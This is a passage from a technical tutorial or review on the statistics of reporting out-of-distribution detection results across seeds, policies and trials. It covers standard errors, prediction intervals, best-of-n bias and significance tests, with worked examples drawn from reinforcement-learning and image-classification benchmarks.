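| 1 | 1 | 100 | 0.0064 + 0.0009 + 0.000144 = 0.00744 | 0.086 |
| 1 | 5 | 20 | 0.0064 + 0.00018 + 0.000144 = 0.00672 | 0.082 |
| 5 | 1 | 20 | 0.00128 + 0.00018 + 0.000144 = 0.00160 | 0.040 |

Using five policies instead of one cuts the standard error by more than half, even though scores vary more between episodes (0.12) than between policies (0.08). With one policy and one detector, an unlimited number of episodes would only reduce the standard error from 0.086 to 0.085.

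A researcher who had only the 100 scores from the first design would not notice the problem. Those scores would have an SD of about 0.12, and dividing by √100 gives a standard error of 0.012. That is the correct standard error for the average score of this particular policy and detector, but it is about seven times too small for the method.

Readers can't tell from a reported SD which level produced it. With the illustrative values, five trials that each use a new policy, a new detector and 20 episodes would have an SD of about 0.090. Five trials of one frozen policy and detector, with only two episodes each, would have an SD of about 0.085. Either design could easily have produced DropConnect's SD of 0.089 at pole length 2 in the 2021 benchmark.

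To separate the levels, researchers need repeats at each one. They can estimate σE² from the variance between episodes scored by the same fit, σD² from the variance between fits for the same policy minus the part due to episodes, and σP² from the variance between the policies' mean scores minus the parts due to fits and episodes. Mittag and colleagues' study with ten policies has repeats at each level for the learned detectors. With only two or three policies, the estimate of σP² is very rough and can be negative, in which case researchers usually set it to zero.

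The model makes several simplifying assumptions:

- The three deviations are independent, and each has the same spread everywhere. AUROC cannot exceed 1, so scores near that limit have less room to vary.
- Every fit gets its own test episodes. If three fits score the same 20 episodes, there are only 20 independent episodes for that policy, and the last term becomes σE²/(nP·nE).
- Every fit also gets its own training episodes. If all the fits for a policy share one set of 30, the luck of that set affects them all and becomes part of the policy term.
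- The score for a set of episodes is the average of their separate AUROCs. A pooled AUROC is not an average of this kind, so the formula describes it only loosely.

For Monte Carlo dropout and ensembles, where a new policy is also a new detector, the first two terms merge into one.

### Ten image classifiers with nearly the same accuracy

The larger measurements of seed effects come from image classification. Researchers usually train a network to sort images into classes, then test whether a detector can recognise images that belong to none of them. Szyc, Walkowiak and Maciejewski (2023), in *Why Out-of-Distribution Detection Experiments Are Not Reliable*, trained a ResNet, a common type of image network, ten times with different seeds. The normal data were CIFAR-10, small photographs in ten classes. The OOD data were SVHN, photographs of house numbers, and CIFAR-100, photographs from 100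 other classes.

The classifier's accuracy hardly changed (mean about 93%, SD about 0.3 percentage points), but some of the detection scores changed a great deal. The table shows five of the seven detectors. The range is the highest score minus the lowest.

| Detector | What it uses | SVHN: mean ± SD | SVHN: range | CIFAR-100: mean ± SD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours (KNN) | Distance to similar training images | 0.768 ± 0.149 | 0.500 | 0.643 ± 0.077 |
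| Mahalanobis | Distance from the average of each class | 0.783 ± 0.063 | 0.230 | 0.639 ± 0.068 |
| Local outlier factor | How isolated an image is from its neighbours | 0.830 ± 0.070 | 0.278 | 0.602 ± 0.038 |
| Maximum probability | The classifier's confidence in its top class | 0.858 ± 0.011 | 0.033 | 0.859 ± 0.004 |
| Free energy | All the classifier's output values together | 0.843 ± 0.015 | 0.048 | 0.878 ± 0.004 |

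The KNN detector ranked anywhere from first to last of the seven on SVHN, depending on the seed. Its AUROC scores across the ten networks covered a range of just over 0.500. Since AUROC cannot exceed 1, at least one network must have given KNN a score below 0.5. That is worse than random guessing, so a researcher who trained only that network would have concluded that the detector was useless.

The three detectors at the top of the table measure distances between features, the internal values the network computes for each image. The other two use the network's final outputs. Szyc and colleagues suggest that retraining gives a classifier with similar boundaries between classes but a different arrangement of images in feature space. This could change the scores of the distance-based detectors, which depend on the whole arrangement, with little effect on accuracy, which depends only on the boundaries.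 These detectors also have to estimate the arrangement from limited data, with about 5,000 images per class and roughly 2,000 features per image.

This explanation fits the ResNet results, but their text experiment showed the opposite pattern. They trained BERT, a language model, on three categories of news article with eight seeds and used a fourth category as OOD data. Accuracy was again stable, at 97.5% with an SD of 0.1 points, but the output-based detectors varied more than the others. Maximum probability had an SD of 0.118 and a range of 0.357, compared with SDs of 0.052 for KNN and 0.026 for Mahalanobis. A detector that is stable with one kind of network and data may therefore be unstable with another.

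Detectors can keep the same ranking even when their scores vary between seeds. On CIFAR-100, the free-energy detector's mean score was 0.0003 higher than that of a detector based on the classifier's largest output value. Both had an SD of 0.004, more than ten times that gap, yet free energy ranked first and the other detector second for all ten networks. Both detectors used the same networks and very similar information, so a seed that raised one score raised the other by almost the same amount.

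Szyc and colleagues also varied other parts of the experiment:

- **Which OOD images they used.** They drew 10,000 images at random from the larger OOD sets, and repeated this 100 times. The SDs were only 0.001 to 0.003.
- **When training stopped.** With SVHN as the OOD data, AUROC rose and fell considerably between late stages of training, although accuracy was almost flat. The ranking of the detectors depended on which stage the researchers chose.
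- **How they divided the normal images.** They split the images into training and test sets in ten different ways. For networks trained on CIFAR-100 and tested on SVHN, every detector's AUROC varied by more than 0.10, while accuracy had an SD of 0.5 points.

Choosing different OOD images had little effect on the scores, so the rest of the variation came from differences between the networks, not from having too few test images.

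### Cases where the seed mattered little

Canevaro, Schmidt and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Out-of-Distribution Detection via Local Neuroplasticity*, also used CIFAR-10 as the normal data but found much less variation. They tested many detectors on six OOD datasets, including SVHN, using three pretrained networks from a standard benchmark. KNN scored 0.927 on SVHN with an SD of 0.003. Szyc and colleagues found an SD about 50 times larger for KNN on the same pair of datasets.

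Canevaro and colleagues used ResNet-18, a much smaller network than the ResNet-152 that Szyc and colleagues mostly used, and a different training procedure. They also tested three networks, compared with ten in the other experiment. If one seed in ten produced a network on which KNN fails badly, a random sample of three seeds would include no such network 73% of the time (0.9³). The small SD could mean that results vary little between seeds, or that the sample was too small to include a bad network.

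Detectors can have different SDs even when they are tested on the same three networks. The OpenGAN detector, which trains its own neural networks, had a mean score of 0.528 on SVHN with an SD of 0.276, so its individual scores must have ranged from very poor to at least quite good.

Canevaro and colleagues also tried to separate the effect of the classifier from that of the detector. Their own detector trains a second network on the classifier's features and compares its responses with those of an untrained copy. The two respond differently to familiar images, because these activate parts of the network that training has changed, and more similarly to unfamiliar ones. The second network starts from random values, so they repeated the test with five detector seeds for each of the three classifiers.

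They report an SD of 0.0053 due to the classifiers and 0.0005 due to the detector seeds, and conclude that the detector's randomness is negligible. But the two figures measure different things. The 0.0053 combines six values, each the SD across the three classifiers on one dataset. The 0.0005 is the SD of five overall averages, each taken over six datasets and three classifiers, and averaging removes much of the noise.

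If the detector's noise were independent across all 18 combinations, the SD for one fit on one dataset would be about √18 times as large, or 0.0022. The classifier's effect would then be about two and a half times the detector's, rather than ten times. The true ratio is probably in between, because a detector seed that does well on one dataset may also do well on the others. Both effects are small, and the classifier's is probably still larger.

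### Separating the training recipe from the seed

Researchers often compare detectors on networks that differ in more than their seeds. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) tested 21 detectors on 56 networks that had the same architecture (ResNet-50) and were trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, but with different training recipes. Some networks learned from distorted or blended images, some from images altered to fool them, and some with longer or more elaborate training schedules. The OOD data came from eight datasets in four categories, ranging from images quite similar to the normal ones to artificial test patterns.

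The researchers then used an analysis of variance to divide the variation in AUROC among its possible causes. The category of OOD data accounted for 34% of it. The interaction between network and detector, meaning that a change of network helps some detectors and harms others, accounted for 21%, more than either the network or the detector did alone. When they left out the OOD images most similar to the normal ones, on which most detectors struggle, the interaction's share rose to 33%. No detector was best throughout, and the best average rank across the 56 networks was 5.15 out of 21.

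None of these shares measures the effect of the seed. The analysis treats each network as a different recipe and includes no repeats of the same recipe under new seeds, so when two networks' scores differ, the data cannot separate the recipe's effect from the seed's. The unexplained 11% of the variation doesn't measure the seed's effect either. Much of it probably comes from differences between datasets in the same category, since the eight datasets are grouped into only four categories.

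Researchers would have to train each recipe several times to separate the two effects. The study by Szyc and colleagues allows only a rough comparison, because its seed experiment used a deeper ResNet and each version in its other experiment was trained only once. That other experiment tested three published versions of a ResNet whose code differs slightly. All three had accuracies between 92.9% and 94.5%, but the AUROC of the largest-output detector on SVHN ranged from 0.701 to 0.890. Across the ten seeds, the same detector's AUROC had an SD of only 0.015. Seed variation of that size is far too small to explain a gap of 0.189, so the change of version probably had a real effect.

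In reinforcement learning, the recipe includes the learning algorithm, the network size, the length of training and the version of the code. A team chooses its recipe and can describe it for others to use, but nobody can know in advance which seeds will turn out well. An SD over trials with different recipes would therefore overstate the variation that someone would see when following one recipe. An SD over seeds does not measure how scores would change if that person changed the recipe.

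### From image classifiers to policies

The sizes of these effects do not carry over directly to reinforcement learning. Many of the image detectors use the classifier's features or outputs, so a new classifier changes their inputs even when the images stay the same. Monte Carlo dropout and ensembles depend on the policy's network in a similar way. PEDM and DEXTER score the states and transitions that the policy produces, so a new policy affects them only through its behaviour. That could make them less sensitive to the seed than KNN was in the ResNet experiment, or more sensitive if the policies behave very differently.

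Test cases are also much scarcer in reinforcement learning. Each test by Szyc and colleagues uses 10,000 separate photographs, while the hundreds of steps in an episode are closely related. In *OOD-RL-Bench*'s check on normal episodes, the CUSUM detector's mean AUROC over 20 episodes had a standard error of about 0.057. Drawing a new set of OOD images changed the image scores by only 0.001 to 0.003. A study with 20 episodes therefore has to account for variation between test sets, which an image study can often ignore.

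Stable performance on the main task does not guarantee stable detection, and this is the finding most likely to apply to policies. The ten ResNets had almost the same accuracy but very different KNN scores, just as the two invented cartpole policies earned the same reward but gave AUROCs of 1.00 and 0.56. Showing that all policies reached a similar reward rules out failed training, but researchers still need to measure how much the detection score varies between them.

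Image researchers can keep the test images fixed while they change the seed, which isolates the effect of the network. A reinforcement-learning study can do something similar with recorded episodes, as *OOD-RL-Bench* does for sensor faults. Recordings from one policy make comparisons between detectors more precise, but they remove the variation between policies that anyone training a new agent would face.

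## How should a mean and standard deviation from a few trials be read?

In the 2021 benchmark, DropConnect's AUROC on cartpole with a push force of 1.0 instead of 10 is 0.791 ± 0.127. The second number is the SD of five scores: 0.748, 0.921, 0.906, 0.768 and 0.612. It measures how spread out those scores are. Readers usually have other questions, such as how close 0.791 is to the average over many more trials, or what score they would get from a trial of their own. Each question needs a separate calculation, and five trials are too few to answer either precisely.

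Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro do not say which steps they repeated in each trial. The calculations below assume that the scores are independent draws from one distribution, but they cannot show which steps a new draw would repeat.

### How uncertain is the mean?

The five scores differ from their mean by −0.043, 0.130, 0.115, −0.023 and −0.179. The squares of these differences add up to 0.0645. Dividing by 4 gives a variance of 0.0161, and its square root is the SD, 0.127. The divisor is 4 instead of 5 because the differences always sum to zero, so any four determine the fifth.

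The standard error of the mean is 0.127/√5 = 0.057. It is smaller than the SD because high and low scores partly cancel out in an average. With more trials, the standard error shrinks towards zero and the SD approaches its true value.

The 95% confidence interval is the mean plus or minus 2.78 standard errors, where 2.78 is the t value for five trials. Here that is 0.791 ± 0.158, or about 0.63 to 0.95, so the long-run average could plausibly be anywhere from mediocre to excellent.

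A common shortcut is to multiply the standard error by 1.96, as *Minute-Scale Training for Microrobot Navigation* (2026) does for its reinforcement-learning results. That multiplier is right when the true SD is known, or when there are enough trials to estimate it almost exactly. Here it would give an interval of 0.68 to 0.90. If the scores are normally distributed, intervals built this way contain the true mean only about 88% of the time with five trials and about 81% with three.

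Error bars of one standard error are weaker still. They form a 68% confidence interval in large samples but only a 58% interval with three observations (*Common misconceptions about data analysis and statistics*). With five, the figure is 63%. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023) also shows that these bars can look misleadingly narrow, but it gives their coverage for ten runs as 50%, when it is about 66%.

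### What would a sixth trial score?

A forecast for one more trial can go wrong in two ways. The true mean may differ from 0.791, and the new score will differ from the true mean. If the true variance of the scores is σ², the first error has variance σ²/n and the second has variance σ². Together they make σ²(1 + 1/n), so the 95% prediction interval is

mean ± t × SD × √(1 + 1/n).

For DropConnect, that is 0.791 ± 2.78 × 0.127 × √1.2, or about 0.40 to 1.18. The upper limit is impossible for an AUROC.

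Another team might repeat the whole experiment and average five new scores. *Introducing prediction intervals for sample means* (Contini, Spence and Stanley, 2024) describes intervals for predicting this new average. The new average has a variance of σ²/5, so the square root becomes √(1/5 + 1/5), and the interval runs from 0.57 to 1.01. A second paper that reported a mean of 0.65 for the same detector and setting would not contradict the first.

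People often mistakenly use the confidence interval for these forecasts. *Prediction Interval*, a paper on judging replications, warns against assuming that a 95% confidence interval will contain 95% of future results. When the interval is computed from five trials with normally distributed scores, it contains the next single score only about 68% of the time and the mean of five new trials about 88% of the time. One of DropConnect's existing scores, 0.612, is outside its 95% confidence interval of 0.63 to 0.95.

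The table gives the half-widths of both intervals as multiples of the observed SD.

| Trials | 95% confidence interval for the mean | 95% prediction interval for one more trial |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | ± 2.48 SDs | ± 4.97 SDs |
| 5 | ± 1.24 SDs | ± 3.04 SDs |
| 10 | ± 0.72 SDs | ± 2.37 SDs |
| 20 | ± 0.47 SDs | ± 2.14 SDs |

With three trials, even the interval for the mean extends two and a half times the printed SD on each side. More trials can make this interval as narrow as desired, but the prediction interval never gets much narrower than two SDs on each side, because extra trials improve the estimate of the detector's average without reducing the variation between trials.

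### Scores that cannot exceed 1

The upper limit of 1.18 comes from treating the scores as normally distributed. A normal distribution is symmetric and has no upper or lower limit. It is a reasonable approximation for scores tightly grouped around 0.7, but not for widely spread scores near 1, which have more room to vary below the mean than above it.

*What Survival Benchmarks Don't Tell You* (2026) reproduces a conference checklist that includes a rule against symmetric error bars that extend outside the possible range. Cutting the interval off at 1 would satisfy that rule, but it would not change the lower limit of 0.40, which depends on the same doubtful assumption.

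One remedy is the logit transform, which replaces each score x with ln(x/(1 − x)). This turns 0.5 into 0 and stretches the scale near 0 and 1 so that it has no upper or lower bound. The researcher calculates the interval on the new scale and converts its endpoints back to the original one.

| | Calculated on the AUROC scale | Calculated on the logit scale |
|---|---|---|
| Centre | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.63 to 0.95 | 0.61 to 0.93 |
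| 95% prediction interval for a sixth trial | 0.40 to 1.18 | 0.25 to 0.98 |

All the limits are now possible scores. The confidence interval has barely changed, but it now describes a slightly different quantity, because averaging the logits and converting the result back does not give the average AUROC. The lower prediction limit has fallen from 0.40 to 0.25, which would mean a detector far worse than guessing. Five scores give almost no information about such extremes, so both limits depend mainly on the assumed shape of the distribution.

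The logit transform can also make the summary worse. The ensemble's scores at pole length 2 were 0.826, 0.862, 0.864, 0.870 and 0.993. On the logit scale, the gap between 0.870 and 0.993 is larger than the gap between 0.5 and 0.95, so the one high score has a large effect on the mean. Converted back to a score, that mean is 0.918, well above four of the five scores. The transform also can't be used on a score of exactly 1, because its logit is undefined.

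A rougher forecast can be made without assuming a shape for the distribution. If six trials are independent draws from the same distribution, the sixth is equally likely to take any place in the ranking. So it has a one in six chance of falling below the lowest of DropConnect's first five scores, 0.612, and the same chance of exceeding the highest, 0.921. Its total chance of falling outside the range of the first five is one in three.

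### Rare failures and skewed scores

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that scores in this field are often skewed or heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme results are more common than a normal distribution would predict. Patterson and colleagues give an example from PuddleWorld, a small navigation task. They trained deep Q-networks many times and found that about 5% of the runs did very badly, while the rest did well. At that rate, a set of ten runs would include no failures about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰), and a set of five about 77% of the time.

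Their scores measure reward, but the same thing could happen with detection. Suppose a detector scores about 0.90 on 19 policies out of 20, with an SD of 0.01, and 0.50 on the twentieth. Its true mean is 0.88 and its true SD is 0.088. Most five-trial studies would report about 0.90 ± 0.01, with a confidence interval from 0.89 to 0.91 that excludes the true mean. A study that included one failure would report 0.82 ± 0.18. Neither result would look wrong by itself, but a reader who saw both would probably suspect that the studies used different methods.

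The textbook suggests bootstrap intervals for scores like these, and Patterson and colleagues recommend them as the default. But a bootstrap can only redraw scores already collected. For DropConnect, redrawing the five scores gives an interval of roughly 0.69 to 0.89, which is narrower than the t interval. It is narrower because the bootstrap is weak with so few trials, not because the mean is better known. *Position* (2024), a study of benchmarking in reinforcement learning, measured how often 95% bootstrap intervals fail and concluded that a few trials per environment may rarely be enough for a rigorous evaluation.

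Patterson and colleagues argue against dropping the highest and lowest scores, because doing so can hide real failures. Some of their agents learned to jump straight off a cliff in every episode, and a user of the algorithm would want to know that. Someone choosing a detector likewise needs to know if it occasionally fails on a new policy.

Showing all five scores is the safest way to report five trials. *Improving transparency and scientific rigor in academic publishing* strongly recommends plots with one dot per observation for small samples. On such a plot, DropConnect's mean of 0.791 falls in a gap between scores of 0.768 and 0.906. Four scores of 0.848 and one of 0.564 would give the same mean and SD, but would suggest a detector that usually works well and occasionally fails.

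DropConnect's scores with a heavier pendulum are a clearer case. They were 0.529, 0.533, 0.543, 0.659 and 0.715, which the appendix summarises as 0.596 ± 0.086. Three trials were barely better than chance and two were moderately good, but none was close to 0.596. There may be two kinds of outcome, although five scores are too few to be sure.

### How well do five trials determine the SD?

An SD calculated from a few trials is a poor estimate of the true SD. GraphPad, a statistics software company, publishes 95% confidence intervals for the true SD of normally distributed data. The interval runs from 0.52 to 6.29 times the observed SD with three observations, from 0.60 to 2.87 times with five, and from 0.69 to 1.83 times with ten.

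For DropConnect's SD of 0.127, the interval runs from 0.076 to 0.365. The upper limit also results from the normal assumption. If no trial ever scored below 0.5, scores with a mean of 0.791 could have an SD of at most 0.247, and only if every trial scored exactly 0.5 or 1. The lower limit is more plausible, because a true SD of 0.08 could have produced these five scores.

The observed SD is also more likely to be too low than too high. With five trials and normally distributed scores, it falls below the true SD 59% of the time. If two teams each ran five trials of the same detector under the same conditions, one team's SD would be at least double the other's about one time in five.

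Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro use SDs to decide which detectors are reproducible. They describe Dropout's cartpole SDs, which go up to 0.069, as low values that show reproducible detection, but write that DropConnect, with SDs from 0.074 to 0.127, is "not always reproducible". With five trials, the interval for the SD of 0.069 is 0.041 to 0.198, and the interval for 0.074 is 0.044 to 0.213. These intervals are almost the same, so five trials are too few to put the two SDs in different categories.

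The broader claim has more support. Averaging the variances over all the cartpole settings gives a typical SD of 0.049 for Dropout and 0.103 for DropConnect. If the true SDs were equal, a ratio this far from 1 would occur only about 1.5% of the time, assuming normal scores and independent trials. DropConnect's scores probably varied more, but the cause may be the detector or the settings, because the two methods were never tested on the same changes to cartpole.

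Even a well-measured low standard deviation only reflects the factors that differed between trials. Another team's implementation of the same algorithm may give a very different result, as with the three implementations of TRPO that Henderson and colleagues compared.

### Consistent scores can still be poor

On a pendulum with a shortened rod, the ensemble scored between 0.583 and 0.619 in all five trials, with an SD of 0.014. Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro call it more robust than the other two methods. The confidence interval for its mean is about 0.58 to 0.62, which is good evidence that the detector is weak. It is almost certainly better than chance, but it still ranks about four in ten pairs of normal and OOD cases in the wrong order.

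A useless detector can be just as consistent. If a program gave random scores to 1,000 normal and 1,000 OOD cases, its AUROC would average 0.5 with an SD of 0.013. In its most variable setting, cartpole with a force of 1.0, DropConnect's worst score was 0.612, close to the ensemble's best on this pendulum. This comparison shows why an SD means little without the mean, though it doesn't show which detector is better because the environments differ.

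How much consistency matters depends on the user. A team that trains and deploys a single agent has only one training run, so a low score in one trial out of five is a serious warning. For a team that needs an AUROC of at least 0.7, DropConnect fell short in one of five trials. The 95% confidence interval for the true failure rate runs from 0.5% to 72%, so the team can conclude that failure is possible but can tell very little about how often it happens.

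An SD of zero is a reason to check the experiment. The ensemble scored 0.823 in all five trials on pixelated Pong images, so the formulas give a standard error of zero and a confidence interval with no width. The same ensemble's scores had an SD of 0.005 under Gaussian noise. Five independent scores with that SD would have about a 1 in 55,000 chance of all rounding to the same value at three decimal places.

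If the researchers scored one ensemble on the same frames five times, as suggested earlier, they have only one observation, and its uncertainty is unknown. Anyone with the code could check whether they did by comparing the seeds, saved networks and test frames across the five trials.

### What can the number after ± mean?

The same five DropConnect scores could appear in a paper in any of the following forms.

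| Printed result | What follows the ± |
|---|---|
| 0.791 ± 0.127 | SD, dividing by n − 1 |
| 0.791 ± 0.114 | SD, dividing by n |
| 0.791 ± 0.057 | Standard error |
| 0.791 ± 0.158 | Half-width of the 95% confidence interval |
| 0.791 ± 0.386 | Half-width of the 95% prediction interval |
| 0.791 ± 0.016 | Variance |

A reader who knows the number of trials can convert most of these measures into the others, but only if the paper states which one it uses. Readers can't rely on convention because it varies by field. According to Habibzadeh (2025), in *On Using Standard Deviation or Standard Error of the Mean*, clinical articles mostly report the SD and basic-science papers the standard error. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) is unusually clear in stating that all its ± values are SDs across seeds, with n as the divisor. Dividing by n instead of n − 1 makes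 the SD 11% smaller with five seeds and 29% smaller with two.

At least one benchmark has reported the variance, as in the last row. Lu and Yan (2026), in *What Remains Without Leaking Test Labels?*, audited the code of UB-GOLD, a benchmark for detecting unusual graphs (networks of points and links, such as the atoms and bonds of a molecule). They found that the reporting function calculates the variance, multiplies it by 100 and prints it after the ±. Scores with an SD of 5 points on a 100-point scale would appear as ± 0.25, making them look 20 times more consistent than they are.

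Readers also need to know what was repeated from trial to trial. CUSUM's standard error in *OOD-RL-Bench*'s check on normal episodes was about 0.057, the same as DropConnect's here, but it reflects only variation between new flights by a single policy.

An SD over environments measures how much mean scores differ between the environments the researchers selected. It leaves out most of the variation between trials, because each environment's trials are averaged first. For example, DropConnect's mean scores in its four cartpole settings are 0.791, 0.824, 0.880 and 0.781. A summary table could report them as 0.819 ± 0.045, which would make DropConnect look steadier than it was in any of the four settings, where the SDs over trials range from 0.074 to 0.127.

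Overlap between the trials' test data can also shrink the spread. In one part of UB-GOLD, every trial uses the same anomalous graphs and draws a new set of normal test graphs from the same collection, so the normal sets overlap. Lu and Yan note that the spread between these trials understates the uncertainty. A reinforcement-learning study would have the same problem if it reused one set of altered episodes in every trial and treated the results as fully independent.

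Authors can prevent much of this confusion by stating in one sentence what their ± values measure. *MemArena* (2026), a benchmark for personal memory assistants, states that its ± values are SDs over three seeds within one fixed simulated world, and that it did not measure variation between worlds. Readers then know that a small SD does not show how an assistant would perform in another world.

### Reporting the best trial

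The highest of several scores is usually above the true mean, even if the trials differ only by chance. For independent normal scores, the expected excess depends only on the SD and the number of trials.

| Trials | Expected best score |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 SDs above the mean |
| 3 | 0.85 SDs above the mean |
| 5 | 1.16 SDs above the mean |
| 10 | 1.54 SDs above the mean |
| 20 | 1.87 SDs above the mean |

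A team can therefore raise its best score just by running more trials. The ensemble's headline AUROC of 0.993 at pole length 2 was the best of five trials, which averaged 0.883 with an SD of 0.064. For five trials with that mean and SD, the expected best score is about 0.957, so 0.993 was higher than expected even for the best of five.

Comparing best scores also favors inconsistent detectors. Two detectors with a true mean of 0.80 and SDs of 0.02 and 0.10 would have expected best scores of 0.82 and 0.92 over five trials. In the 2021 results for the heavier pendulum, Dropout's mean was 0.684 and DropConnect's was 0.596, but their best scores were much closer, at 0.726 and 0.715, because DropConnect's scores varied more.

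Reporting the average alongside the best score, as *Sparse Attention as Compact Kernel Regression* (2026) does for three seeds, is much better than reporting the best score alone. Readers can then roughly estimate the missing SD by dividing the difference between the best score and the average by 0.85 for three trials, or by 1.16 for five. For the ensemble at pole length 2, this method gives 0.095, while the actual SD is 0.064.

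If each trial trains a new system, a team can legitimately choose the best of five to deploy. That system's original score is too optimistic, because the team chose it partly for its luck in the test episodes. A fair estimate requires testing it on episodes that were not used to make the choice.

A detector changes during training, and programs save copies of it, called checkpoints, as it does. The code for the UB-GOLD benchmark keeps the checkpoint with the highest AUROC on the test graphs, which amounts to reporting the best of many attempts within a single run. Lu and Yan measured how much this selection raises scores by retraining the benchmark's 12 detectors with three seeds on eight datasets. On average, the selected checkpoint scored 5.32 points higher than the final one, on a scale of 0 to 100.

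They then took the stage of training that was best with one seed and scored the checkpoint from the same stage with another seed. The average gain over the final checkpoint fell to 2.55 points (95% interval 1.16 to 4.02), about half its earlier size. The gain varied widely between detectors. InfoGraph-OCSVM gained 6.34 points, down from 7.04, while SIGNET and GOOD-D scored 2.69 and 0.83 points lower than they did at the final checkpoint.

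Some of the lost half may have been a real improvement, since a checkpoint might be better in its own run even if the same stage is no better in another. In a second test, Lu and Yan therefore kept the run fixed, chose the checkpoint using half of the test graphs, and scored it on the other half, where it beat the final checkpoint by 2.86 points. Choosing and scoring on the same half gave a gain of 6.50 points, so 3.64 of those points depended on using the same graphs for both steps.

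They also calculated the effect of reporting the best of three seeds instead of the average, using the final checkpoint each time. This added 2.57 points. The SD across seeds averaged 2.70 points, but SDs from three normally distributed scores are about 11% too low on average, so the true SD is probably near 3.05. The best of three such scores is on average about 0.85 SDs above the mean. That gives an expected gain of about 2.6 points, so ordinary variation between seeds is enough to explain the whole improvement.

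## When is one detector reliably better than another?

One detector is reliably better than another when the gap between their mean scores is too large for ordinary variation between trials to explain. Checking this requires the uncertainty of the gap. Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro tested both the ensemble and DropConnect in 12 settings, one on cartpole and 11 on Pong. Five trials are enough to separate the two detectors in some settings but not in others.

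### Three worked comparisons

Welch's t-test compares two means without assuming that both sets of scores have the same spread. For cartpole with a pole length of 2, the steps are:

1. Subtract the means: 0.8830 − 0.8796 = 0.0034 in the ensemble's favour.
2. Divide each variance by its number of trials, which gives a = 0.00408/5 = 0.00082 for the ensemble and b = 0.00781/5 = 0.00156 for DropConnect. The standard error of the difference is √(a + b) = 0.0488.
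3. Calculate the degrees of freedom, which determine the t multiplier: (a + b)² / [a²/4 + b²/4] = 7.3. The multiplier for a 95% interval is then 2.346.
4. Multiply: 2.346 × 0.0488 = 0.114. The interval is 0.003 ± 0.114, or −0.111 to 0.118.

A permutation test assumes that the two detectors are interchangeable, so any five of the ten scores could equally well have carried the label "ensemble". There are 252 ways to assign that label to five scores. The p-value is the share of those assignments in which the two group means differ by at least as much as they do under the real labels, in either direction.

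| Setting | Ensemble | DropConnect | Difference and 95% Welch interval | Welch p | Permutation p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole, pole length 2 | 0.883 | 0.880 | 0.003 ± 0.114 | 0.95 | 244/252 = 0.97 |
| Pong, Gaussian noise 0.38 | 0.825 | 0.815 | 0.010 ± 0.015 | 0.16 | 38/252 = 0.15 |
| Pong, motion blur (15, 8) | 0.897 | 0.695 | 0.203 ± 0.016 | below 0.001 | 2/252 = 0.008 |

On cartpole, the data are consistent with either detector having a true advantage of 0.1. Under Gaussian noise, the ensemble may be slightly better, but the interval for the difference includes zero. Under motion blur, every ensemble score is higher than every DropConnect score, so of all the ways to divide the scores between the two detectors, only the actual division and the one that swaps the detectors give such a large gap.

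All these figures are valid only if the trials are independent. The constant pixelation scores suggest that the five Pong trials reused one trained ensemble. If they also reused one DropConnect network, the motion-blur result shows only that this ensemble beats that network. A gap of 0.2 might well remain after retraining, but the p-value would not be evidence of that.

### Is the ensemble steadier?

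Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro also claim that the ensemble's scores vary less. At pole length 2, DropConnect's SD is 0.089 and the ensemble's is 0.064, a ratio of 1.4. The usual test for a difference in spread, the F test, compares the two variances. With five trials each, the difference is significant at the 5% level only if the larger variance is at least 9.6 times the smaller, an SD ratio of about 3.1. A ratio of 1.4 gives a p-value of 0.54, and the 95% interval for the true ratio runs from 0.45 to 4.3.

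The F test also depends heavily on the scores being normally distributed. The ensemble's score of 0.993 accounts for most of its spread. Without it, the ensemble's SD would be 0.020 and the ratio would be 4.4, enough to pass the test. Dropping a score after seeing the results would be improper, but the effect of doing so shows that these trials provide little evidence about steadiness.

### Overlapping error bars decide nothing

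The common check of whether two mean ± SD ranges overlap cannot show whether one detector is reliably better, because an SD does not shrink as trials accumulate. Under Gaussian noise of 0.38, the ranges are 0.802 to 0.827 for DropConnect and 0.819 to 0.830 for the ensemble. With 50 trials each and the same means and SDs, these ranges would be unchanged, but the 95% confidence interval for the difference would be 0.010 ± 0.004, which excludes zero. Ranges that don't overlap can mislead too, because with three trials each and equal SDs, ranges that just touch correspond to a p-value of about 0.07.

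Confidence intervals are better, but requiring that they not overlap is too strict a test. Under the strongest impulse noise, which turns 27% of the pixels black or white, the ensemble's mean is 0.830 (interval 0.825 to 0.835) and DropConnect's is 0.814 (0.801 to 0.826). These intervals overlap slightly, yet the Welch interval for the difference, 0.004 to 0.028, excludes zero. The two means are unlikely to be wrong by their full margins in opposite directions at once, so the uncertainty of the difference is smaller than the sum of the two margins.

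*Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) calculates an interval for the difference between two methods whenever their individual intervals overlap. *Intelligent resource allocation in wireless networks via deep reinforcement learning* (2026) treats methods as separated at the 5% level when their intervals do not overlap. That rule is cautious if the intervals are accurate, but the paper calculates them with a bootstrap, which tends to make intervals too narrow when there are few seeds.

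### How the tests behave with few trials

Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2019), in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Statistical Comparisons of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, measured how often common tests find a difference that does not exist. They drew two samples from distributions with the same centre, applied each test at the 5% level, and repeated this 1,000 times for each combination of conditions. The distributions were normal, skewed or two-humped, with equal or unequal spreads. They also used real rewards from two reinforcement-learning algorithms, each trained 192 times.

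Welch's test performed best, but when at least one distribution was skewed, its false-positive rate could reach about 10%, even with many trials. Colas and colleagues suggest a significance threshold of 0.01 when the distribution's shape is uncertain, as it usually is with five detection scores. The p-value for the motion-blur gap is well below 0.01, but the p-value for the strongest impulse noise is 0.02.

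Researchers often switch to the Mann–Whitney test, which uses only the ranks of the scores, when their data do not look normal. In the simulations, switching gave worse results if the two distributions had different shapes. Comparing a skewed distribution with a symmetric one produced high false-positive rates, which rose with the number of trials. Detection scores can easily differ in this way, for example if one detector occasionally fails on a new policy and the other never does.

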